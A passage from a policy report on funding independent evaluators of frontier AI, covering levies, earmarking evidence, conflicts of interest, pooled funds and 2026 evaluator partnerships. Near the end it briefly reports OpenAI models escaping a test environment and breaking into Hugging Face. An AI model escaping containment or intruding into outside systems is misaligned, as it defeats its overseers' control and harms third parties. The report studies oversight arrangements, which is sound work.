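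Congress cannot withdraw more than it would otherwise have given, so a small starting budget limits the loss. If Congress would have given $10 million, evaluators could lose at most 20 cents of each dollar raised by a $50 million levy. Britain's institute could lose more because it receives £60 million a year. Ministers could answer a £50 million levy with a £50 million cut, leaving the total unchanged.

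The loss grows if general funding would otherwise have risen. The table assumes that a levy raises $50 million and Congress then provides no general funding.

| General funding without the levy | Budget with the levy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, as now | $50 million | $40 million |
| $27 million, the White House request for 2027 | $50 million | $23 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
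| $84 million, IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI | $50 million | a loss of $34 million |

In the last case, the levy leaves evaluators worse off than if it had never passed. They could not prove this, because nobody can observe what Congress would have appropriated without the levy. The record would show only that Congress had dropped a $10 million appropriation.

The amount at risk also depends on how broadly the law defines the levy's purpose. If the levy paid for "AI safety research and testing", legislators could argue that it also covered much of the $55 million or more that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research in 2026, and could withdraw more than the levy raised. A levy that paid only for tests of frontier models would leave them less existing funding to replace.

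### Lottery money for schools

Researchers have studied substitution most closely in US state lotteries, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others put them in the general fund. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed the 38 states with lotteries, 16 of which earmarked profits for primary and secondary education. Between 50 and 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents in states that used the general fund. Districts spent at least 80% of what they received on schools, so at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar went to schools.

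Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, estimate that a typical extra dollar of a state's own revenue raises education spending by about 30 cents. By this measure, the earmark itself added another 20 to 40 cents, and legislators used the rest of the dollar for something else.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. An earlier study, *Economic Analysis of State Lotteries in the United States* (Zhang 2004), measured school spending instead of payments to districts. It found that spending rose by 60 to 80 cents for each earmarked dollar and by about 50 cents for each dollar in the general fund, a gap of only 10 to 30 cents. States also choose whether to earmark, and voters who care a lot about schools may be more likely to demand both an earmark and a bigger school budget. That would make earmarks look more effective than they are.

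Novarro's *Does Earmarking Matter?* (2002) finds that a lottery dollar earmarked for education raised school spending by about 36 cents more than an unearmarked dollar. This is a little surprising, because states spend far more on schools than lotteries bring in, so legislators can obey the earmark and still choose whatever total they like. Economists call money's tendency to stick where it lands the flypaper effect. It also appears in federal grants to states, where most estimates lie between 30 and 70 cents on the dollar, according to Crowley and Hoffer.

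These percentages don't apply directly to an American evaluation fund. If each levy dollar added 50 to 70 cents to total spending, a $50 million levy would add $25 million to $35 million. For that to happen, Congress would have to withdraw at least $15 million, but CAISI has only $10 million. Schools lose more because they receive much more general funding that can be withdrawn. The lottery figures would be a more plausible guide for Britain.

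### Other earmarked revenue

Studies that look beyond lotteries have found weaker effects. *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (Dye and McGuire, 1992) examined state spending on schools, highways and aid to other local governments, as well as total spending. An extra earmarked dollar raised spending by much less than a dollar or not at all. Where a category relied more heavily on earmarked money, spending on it was the same or lower.

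Crowley and Hoffer examined 15 earmarks, such as income tax reserved for education and fuel tax reserved for highways, using data from 49 states for 1988, 1993 and 2005. Eight earmarks had no detectable effect on the spending they were supposed to increase, and two seemed to reduce it. An extra dollar of sales tax earmarked for education was associated with 23 cents more spending on education and 73 cents more on everything else. Crowley and Hoffer conclude that legislators use popular causes to win tax increases that enlarge the whole budget. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, funded and published the paper.

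Some of the estimates can't be taken literally. Each dollar of alcohol tax earmarked for education was associated with $15 more education spending, which no earmark could plausibly cause. The study had only 146 observations, so "no effect" sometimes means that the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. The sales tax estimate of 23 cents is statistically compatible with anything from a loss of 9 cents to a gain of 56 cents, a range that overlaps with the lottery results.

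Colleges may be a better comparison for AI evaluators than schools, since legislators find college budgets easy to cut. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* notes that people have called higher education the most elastic part of state budgets and that few rules, if any, stop legislators from replacing its existing funding with lottery money. The research behind it, published by Bell, Wehde and Stucky as *Supplement or Supplant?*, used data on all 50 states from 1990 to 2009 and found that lottery earmarks slightly increased total appropriations. The earmarks were also associated with a large rise in scholarships for students with good grades and a fall in aid for poorer students.

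An AI levy might similarly change what evaluators do more than how much they can spend. Developers and legislators would notice if tests of famous new models stopped. Work on better measurement methods attracts much less attention, so Congress could cut its funding without much complaint while the levy paid for the tests.

Evidence from casino taxes is mixed. *The Fiscal Impact of Legalized Casino Gambling* (Nichols, Tosun and Yang, 2015) used county data from 1987 to 2007 and found that casino openings had no significant effect on average government spending per person. But in states that had to share casino taxes with counties, county spending rose by more than 12%, according to The Journalist's Resource. A legal right to the money may therefore affect whether spending rises, though the researchers couldn't tell whether counties were simply spending the new revenue or paying for problems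 that casinos had caused.

Maryland's casinos had paid $1.7 billion into the state's Education Trust Fund by early 2017, while Baltimore's schools faced a $129 million shortfall (Burnette, 2017, *Despite Gaming Revenues, Md. Districts Face Deficits*). The shortfall doesn't prove that casino money replaced other school funding, because school costs could have risen. But *Despite Casino Revenue, Md. Districts Face Deficits, Baltimore Sun Finds* (Burnette, 2017) describes a pattern across the country in which legislators replace existing school money with the new tax revenue and use the savings to fill other gaps or cut taxes. In 2018, Maryland's voters amended the state constitution to require that casino money add to school funding rather than replace it.

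Nevada's cannabis taxes have provided $700 million for schools since 2018. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada schools received $700M from cannabis since 2018* quotes experts who say the money is "unequivocally" reaching schools, after legislators stopped sending some of it to the state's rainy day fund. This shows where the tax money goes, but not how much legislators would have given schools without it.

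Donors can also offset earmarked money by giving less. In *Education's gambling problem*, Jones used donor surveys and non-profits' tax returns to find that gifts to education groups fell when a state introduced a lottery to support education. The non-profits didn't seem to be asking for less money, and donors apparently reacted to publicity about the lottery. METR and other non-profit testers rely heavily on philanthropy, so a well-publicised levy could cost them donations even if it paid only for government testers. But a few large foundations provide much of their philanthropic funding, and these would probably follow the details of the levy more closely than a typical school donor would.

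### Surpluses in federal trust funds

Nataraj and Shoven (2004), in *Has the Unified Budget Undermined the Federal Government Trust Funds?*, asked whether saving in federal trust funds increases the government's total saving. The question matters because Congress raised payroll taxes in 1983 to build up a Social Security surplus before a large generation retired.

They compared the yearly surplus of all federal trust funds with the surplus or deficit in the rest of the federal budget from 1949 to 2003, controlling for economic conditions, wages, interest rates and long-term trends. Each extra dollar of trust fund surplus was associated with a $1.54 worsening in the rest of the budget, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.56 to $2.53. If trust fund savings had no effect on other decisions, the rest of the budget would not change when the funds saved more.

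They blame the government's emphasis since 1970 on a single budget total that includes the trust funds. If the funds save $100 billion and the rest of the government runs a $100 billion deficit, the total looks balanced, so Congress feels free to spend more or cut taxes. They found no significant offset from 1949 to the late 1960s, when policy focused on a budget that excluded the trust funds.

The estimated offset for 1970 to 2003 is about $2.50 or more for every dollar saved, which is hard to explain by substitution alone because a $1 surplus can hide only $1 of overspending. Income tax cuts and military spending in the 1980s happened while the trust funds were growing, and may have enlarged the deficit for reasons unrelated to the surpluses. A Congressional Research Service report says there is also evidence that trust fund surpluses reduce the deficit and increase public saving. *The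 effects of trust fund surpluses* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) presents two theoretical models that both predict an offset of less than a dollar.

Even with a precise answer, we would learn little about a small evaluation fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* (2010), the government had about 200 trust funds, but the 12 largest received over 98% of the income, so Nataraj and Shoven's research is mainly about Social Security and a few other very large funds. They also measure the government's saving, not its spending on each fund's purpose. Their research is relevant to an AI fund's reserve, because unspent money in the fund makes the government's total deficit look smaller and could encourage Congress to spend more elsewhere.

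### Why economists disagree about earmarks

The traditional advice in public finance is to raise money in the least harmful way, pool it, and spend it where it does the most good. James Buchanan challenged this in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) by looking at the budget from a voter's position. Suppose a voter wants to pay $30 for roads and $10 for parks, but the legislature always divides revenue equally. A $40 tax provides $20 for each, which is too little for roads and too much for parks. A $60 tax provides the right amount for roads but three times what the voter wants for parks. If each service had its own tax, the voter could choose both amounts.

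According to *The broken bridge of public finance*, Buchanan wanted to link taxes to spending so that politicians would face the same trade-offs as people planning their own budgets. The article argues that modern earmarks have come to disguise spending on unrelated things, and uses taxes on sugary drinks as its main example.

Buchanan's argument fits an AI levy badly because it assumes that the people who choose the service also pay for it. With a levy on a few developers, voters could demand more testing at no direct cost to themselves. Developers would probably choose less, since much of the benefit goes to other people. Dieter Bös adds in *Earmarked Taxation* (1999) that some agency has to organise the vote and will have its own interest in the outcome. An evaluator that proposed its own levy would have such an interest.

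A better argument for an AI earmark is that current legislators don't trust future ones. In *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, Brett and Keen (2000) try to explain why US environmental taxes often feed environmental trust funds, although under standard theory the money should go toward cutting more harmful taxes. They argue that a government that may lose power has reason to commit the money to its preferred use while it still can.

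Suppose the current government wants $50 million of testing and thinks its successor is equally likely to want $50 million or $10 million. If the money comes from general revenue, spending after the election will average $30 million. An earmark that the successor leaves alone keeps spending at $50 million, but makes the money hard to move if that turns out to be too much. The earmark is worth having if the government fears its successor's priorities more than its own mistakes, and if the successor would find the earmark hard to repeal.

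*Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy* (Marsiliani and Renström, 2000) models a related problem in which elected politicians make promises about pollution that they later prefer to break. In the model, earmarking helps politicians keep these promises, but it can't achieve everything a binding promise would.

In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on US trust funds, political scientist Eric Patashnik (2000) examines how well such promises have lasted. He argues that commitments can be useful even though Congress can repeal them, and that they still leave Congress some choice. Trust funds let supporters appeal to moral rights, and they have made politicians honour long-term commitments. They have been much worse at setting aside real resources in advance. They work best when they are designed to use politicians' incentives rather than override them.

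That finding is discouraging for AI evaluation. Workers who have paid into Social Security believe they have earned their pensions, and they punish politicians who threaten those pensions. Developers who paid an AI levy would have no similar attachment to the tests, and the public that benefited would not have paid directly. Public support may not be enough either. A 1980 survey found that 85% of Americans favoured President Carter's plan to put revenue from a tax on oil companies' windfall profits into an energy trust fund, but Congress passed the tax and rejected the fund (Patashnik 2000, *Putting Trust in the US Budget*).

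An earmark can also help a levy pass. A Tax Notes article on cannabis taxes (2020) cites research showing that voters are more favorable to a tax when the money benefits the people who pay it or repairs a harm that the taxed activity causes. Testing dangerous AI models fits the second description well. If legislators would not pass the levy without the earmark, earmarking would leave evaluators better off even if Congress took back half of the money by cutting general funding.

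Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest that an earmark could encourage legislators to add money, because voters reward spending on schools, or it could reassure poorly informed voters while legislators move money elsewhere. Few voters know CAISI's budget, so the second outcome seems more likely for AI evaluation.

### When the tax decides the budget

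The standard objection to earmarks is that they tie spending to what the tax raises instead of what the purpose needs. A columnist in the Indianapolis Business Journal points out that important programmes can be underfunded while less important ones have more than they need, because one tax grows faster than another. Michigan drivers pay for roads through fuel and vehicle taxes, but the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (2015) says that revenue from these taxes has not kept pace with the investment that roads need.

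Earmarks also reduce the money that legislators can redirect when priorities change. Michigan dedicated nearly 63% of its major state taxes to specific uses in 2014. Two decades earlier, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan had argued that a service important enough to earmark should easily win money in the ordinary budget, and that a service that can't may be less important than its supporters think.

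This argument is strong for roads, because voters can see what condition they are in. It is weaker for AI evaluation, because voters can't see that a test wasn't run, and the harm it might have prevented may not appear for years. The loss of flexibility is also tiny, since a $150 million fund would be about 0.002% of federal spending. But supporters of almost every small earmark can say the same, which helps explain why governments have hundreds of them.

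A cost-recovery fee avoids part of the problem because it is based on an approved budget, but it moves the political argument from the appropriations committee to whoever approves that budget.

### A levy-funded evaluator and an appropriated one

A fixed-rate levy tends to limit an evaluator's budget as well as protect it. Suppose two evaluators each spend $50 million a year, one from a levy with a standing appropriation and the other from annual appropriations. The levy-funded evaluator is safer in a bad year, but it may find it harder to grow. If new models raise the cost of adequate testing to $84 million, the evaluator with annual appropriations has to persuade Congress to give it another $34 million at the expense of other programmes. The levy-funded evaluator has to ask for a higher rate, which a handful of wealthy companies will oppose, or for general funding, which legislators can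 refuse by pointing out that it already has its own tax.

*Hyping hypothecation*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, distinguishes two kinds of hypothecation, the British term for earmarking. Under pure hypothecation, a tax determines all of a programme's spending, roughly as the television licence fee does for the BBC. Under incremental hypothecation, the government earmarks only the extra revenue from a tax increase. An evaluator funded entirely by a levy is an example of the pure kind. It has no general funding to lose, so its total budget is easy to check. An evaluator that received $10 million of general money on top of its $50 million levy would have more to spend, but it could lose the $10 million in any year.

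Taxpayers would see substitution differently from evaluators. People who think AI companies should pay for tests of their own products could reasonably count a levy that replaces public money as a success. Substitution breaks a promise only if legislators presented the levy as extra money for evaluation.

The comparison also assumes that Congress would appropriate $50 million, but it has never given CAISI close to that much. Today, a levy of that size would almost certainly leave American evaluators with more money, even if it replaced all of their appropriations. The British institute already has a substantial budget, so a levy would need to raise much more than £60 million a year to guarantee a real increase. If it raised £150 million and ministers withdrew all general funding, the institute would gain £90 million.

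## Paying evaluators without giving the payers control

Even if a levy raises new money and passes every dollar to evaluators, the companies they test might still get the results they want. A developer can pick a lenient assessor if it chooses its own, or keep an honest one away from the evidence if it controls access. If the levy needs regular renewal, the payers can also bargain over the regulator's targets, such as how quickly it must finish reviews.

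### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to grade those securities. Uma Kalkar and colleagues, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how a bank that failed to get an AAA from one agency went to another. Investors relied on the grades, and when the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

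A developer that chooses which evaluation to publish can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model. If the developer can hire three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and company staff often move in the same circles and share ideas about AI risk. If that leads evaluators to make the same mistakes, the developer gains less by shopping around, but every evaluator may miss the same danger.

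In 2010 the US Senate tried to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing the credit rating agencies they pay. It passed an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to each new security. The final law ordered a study first, the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies. The agencies had an established business to defend by 2010. The market for AI evaluation is much younger, so legislators may find it easier to change.

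### What happened when somebody else paid

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

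Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the ordinary system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that a central pool would work without the repeat measurements or the bonus. An AI fund that copied only the pool might get a weaker result. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two teams that test a model for deception may disagree because their methods differ.

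### An administrator between the developer and the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a ring-fenced fund administrator that would collect the fees, choose the evaluators, and pay them. The administrator would sit inside the body that licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) but be governed separately, with no developers or IVOs taking part in its governance.

Companies would pay in advance, so a developer that saw an unwelcome draft could not hold back the fee. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

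| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Assessments and continued monitoring, matched to the expertise each one needs |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, responses to incidents, and retests after a developer fixes a problem |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open, time-limited grants for reusable tests, training and checks of evaluators' skill |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing findings across many assessments |
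| Administration and oversight | The register of evaluators, security, financial audits and appeals |

The protected reserve pays for a second look when documented evidence justifies one, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto the work. It is different from savings for a year of low revenue. The paper doesn't suggest how much to put in each account. A $150 million fund that kept 15% for the reserve would have $22.5 million to check its own evaluators. The Gujarat experiment included such checks, but a simple pool would leave them out.

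To compete for an assignment, an IVO submits a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee first judges competence, security and staffing, then compares prices only among the bids that pass. Its members serve fixed terms and disclose conflicts of interest. Suppose one IVO bids $2 million without any cybersecurity specialists, and two qualified IVOs bid $3 million and $3.4 million. The $2 million bid would win an auction on price alone, but the committee would reject it and compare the other two. The committee would also rotate work among qualified IVOs. The developer could object to the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

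The winner gets paid in stages, for instance after collecting the data, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting its final assessment. Payment depends on whether certified evaluators followed the approved plan and justified any changes. The winner earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for reporting more failures. Withholding extra pay for failures is compatible with the Gujarat bonus, which rewarded accuracy and gave auditors no reason to exaggerate pollution.

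Funding alone would not give evaluators access to a company's information, so Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that can order the company to hand it over. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. If a developer withheld its records, the evaluator would report publicly that nobody could confirm the developer's model was safe.

The weakest part of the plan is the administrator's position inside the licensing body. An IVO that annoyed the body's leaders could lose both its licence and its assignments, even with rules on separate governance. Putting the administrator in a different institution would cost more but remove that threat. There would also be little competition at first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety assessments of frontier AI at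 non-profits and government institutes. For a difficult test, the committee might have only one qualified bidder, whose staff the developer being tested might be trying to hire.

### Pools that companies run themselves

Some proposals would create the pool without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. A non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

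One model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The owners had reason to want strict inspections, because they stood to lose their factories and, as insurers, paid for one another's accidents. AI developers share that interest only in part, because much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who neither built nor bought it.

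The Koivula and Tlaie plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That fund is a voluntary pool that began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, its main purpose was to develop new tests of dangerous capabilities, and an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, would run it with advice from independent experts. It has made two rounds of grants, and the second drew over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

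The separation between payers and administrator did not last. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has since managed the money itself. No rule required a new independent administrator, so control passed to an association that the donors had founded, though nobody seems to have planned this as a takeover. The harm is probably small, because the fund mainly pays for research and doesn't buy verdicts on its donors' models. A fund that did buy verdicts would need to name a successor administrator in its founding documents.

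The fund is also too small to support an industry of evaluators. Its $10 million, spread over several years, is less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress estimated a limited version of CAISI would cost for one year.

Brundage and colleagues consider a wider range of payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers in high-risk sectors and an industry-wide levy. They think even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. But they find little evidence on how well these funding models work and recommend research before anyone picks one. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk.

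However, an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that the global scale of AI risks makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurers might pay for good tests of everyday failures, but a levy would have to fund tests of catastrophic ones.

### Drug-review fees and deadlines

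US drug companies don't choose who reviews their products at the FDA, and they owe the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. This avoids the rating agencies' problem. The companies' influence comes through review deadlines, which are among the performance goals the FDA negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the fee law every five years. The agency aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six.

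Reviews became much faster after the fees began. The GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2003, attributed the faster reviews mainly to the larger staff and found little sign that the source of the staff's pay made a difference.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The GAO compared new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees with those approved in the eight years after. Companies later withdrew 3.1% of the earlier group and 3.5% of the later group for safety reasons. The later group had roughly 260 drugs, so the difference amounts to about one drug.

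Studies of the deadlines found a clearer effect. In 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it. A fuller 2012 study by Carpenter and others again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems once on sale. Its evidence suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion inside the agency.

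Defenders of the fees can reply that slow reviews also kill people. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew. On these figures the system did more good than harm, even if the deadlines caused some bad decisions.

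AI developers would have at least as much reason to bargain for speed. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who also cite reports of developers giving outside testers very little time. A fee agreement might promise results within 30 days. Drug companies have to wait for the FDA, but AI developers don't have to wait for an evaluator, so a late report might no longer matter. The evaluator would be tempted to run only the tests that fit the schedule.

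A levy that expires every five years would give developers a chance to bargain each time it came up for renewal. Since 2007 the FDA has had to consult patient groups and publish minutes of its fee negotiations with industry. Legislators could copy that rule for AI or exclude developers from talks about targets. They should also ensure that an evaluator doesn't lose any of its budget for reporting that it ran out of time.

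### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently changed how it funds work on gambling harm, and a voluntary AI fund might one day need the same change. Gambling companies' licences used to require them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but there was no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to a charity called GambleAware, which decided how to spend it. GambleAware was formally independent, but in 2022 NHS England stopped taking its money for gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with treatment that the industry had paid for.

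A statutory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies now owe between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying winnings, with online operators at the top rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money, and the government has fixed the split. Half goes to treatment through the NHS. Another 30% goes to prevention, led in England by a government health office, and 20% goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The Scottish and Welsh governments handle treatment and prevention in their own countries.

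The government expected the gambling levy to raise up to £100 million a year, about twice what GambleAware had been receiving in donations. Gambling companies no longer decide how much they pay or who receives the money. It is too early to know whether fewer people are suffering harm.

Ministers now have the power over funding that donors gave up, so the levy protects the research from the gambling industry's influence but not from the government's. The change also disrupted existing services. GambleAware announced that it would close by March 2026, and charities that had relied on it had to seek money from new bodies with new rules. If an AI levy led foundations to stop funding non-profit testers, those testers could run short of money before the first public grant arrived. Legislators could avoid this by providing for bridging grants in the first year.

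### The case for letting developers pay directly

Direct payment is much faster than a compulsory fund, which needs a law, an administrator, a fee schedule and a set of qualified evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators with greater access to AI companies' systems. Six days later Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do this work. Anthropic and Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to building capacity for it, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. If Anthropic spends its share evenly, it will spend at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's budget.

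Evaluators who work inside a company can also see more than outsiders. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the partnership's evaluators are meant to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. A tester who receives only the finished model can miss a danger that appeared in training and then became harder to detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting such evaluators now. It calls for continuous assessments that cover at least how the company monitors and restricts its own AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators should have the same access as company staff doing similar work, under terms agreed in advance.

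Direct payment is reasonable when a developer wants advice, because a company that hires specialists to find flaws in its model before release has every reason to want the truth. It becomes a problem when the public or a regulator relies on the same report. A pooled fund could pay for the assessments that others rely on, while each developer kept buying advice from any firm that wasn't also assessing it. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar IVOs from selling advisory services to the companies they assess, as US law bars auditors from selling certain services to their clients.

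Anthropic said that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources" (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

### The partnerships that began in September 2026

Accenture is also one of Anthropic's business partners. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two firms were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. On the day of the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Accenture clearly does not meet one of them, which AFP reports as a requirement that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. A similar conflict helped ruin Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which Koivula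 and Tlaie say earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

The next dispute was over control of what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. One idea in the talks was to bar evaluators working inside one lab from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but leave an evaluator dependent on a single company.

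Anthropic then gave better terms to the non-profit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need approval to publish.

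METR takes no money from AI companies. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Few other evaluators could fund themselves this way. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

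OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said they could use some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use. Apollo has some protection, since OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

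METR is the most useful comparison because it worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI and took payment from neither. It has something close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Since neither company paid, the difference must come from what each was willing to allow. A levy would free evaluators from needing a developer's money, but they would still need the developer's permission unless the law also gave them a right of access.

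METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows how much access matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, but had only six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

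Evaluators can also depend on developers for access to the models. METR discloses that AI companies have given it access and tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) classifies a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but company credits as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. Among the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, but the same reasoning applies to any evaluator that relies on donated credits. A levy-funded evaluator should buy its tokens at the price other customers pay, and the law should forbid developers to cut off its account during a test.

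## How current AI laws and bills protect their money

New York has enacted an assessment on large AI developers. The other American proposals to fund AI oversight or tax AI are bills, a discussion draft and a senator's policy paper. None of them reserves government money for testing AI models. One would make developers buy tests themselves, one would permit Congress to fund a centre that runs tests, and one mentions testing as a possible use of a much larger fund.

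Eight questions help compare the funding clauses in these laws and bills. What charge does the clause impose, and who sets the amount? Who holds the money, and who releases it? Which uses does the clause allow, and does it protect a baseline of general funding? Who reports on the spending, and who can sue if the money goes elsewhere?

### New York's assessment on developers

The RAISE Act is New York's safety law for frontier AI. From 1 January 2027, it will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of running the law (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers,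 will administer the law.

The department sets the amount. It must divide among the developers "the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" of administering their obligations. If the office spends $5 million on this work, the developers together owe $5 million. Section 1428 does not cap the total.

New York's law requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify what they should be proportional to. Suppose five developers share the $5 million charge and one earns half of their combined revenue. That developer owes $1 million if the department splits the charge equally and $2.5 million if it splits it by revenue. New York could avoid some of the EU's trouble over its platform fee by choosing its measure in a formal regulation before charging developers.

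Section 1428 creates no fund for developers' payments. New York's constitution forbids payments from the state treasury without an appropriation, so the legislature will decide in the state budget how much the office may spend. Developers could therefore pay on time while the office waited for permission to spend the money.

The money may be spent only on administering the law, which would include handling the disclosure statements that developers file. Section 1428 does not mention testing models. The phrase "indirect costs" is also open to dispute. If the department assigned the office a tenth of what it spends on rent, computer systems and legal staff, developers would pay for things the department would have bought anyway. They could not easily check the calculation, because section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed but not an account of its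 spending.

The lack of a protected baseline matters less in New York than it would in Washington, because New York's office is new and has no general funding for the assessment to replace.

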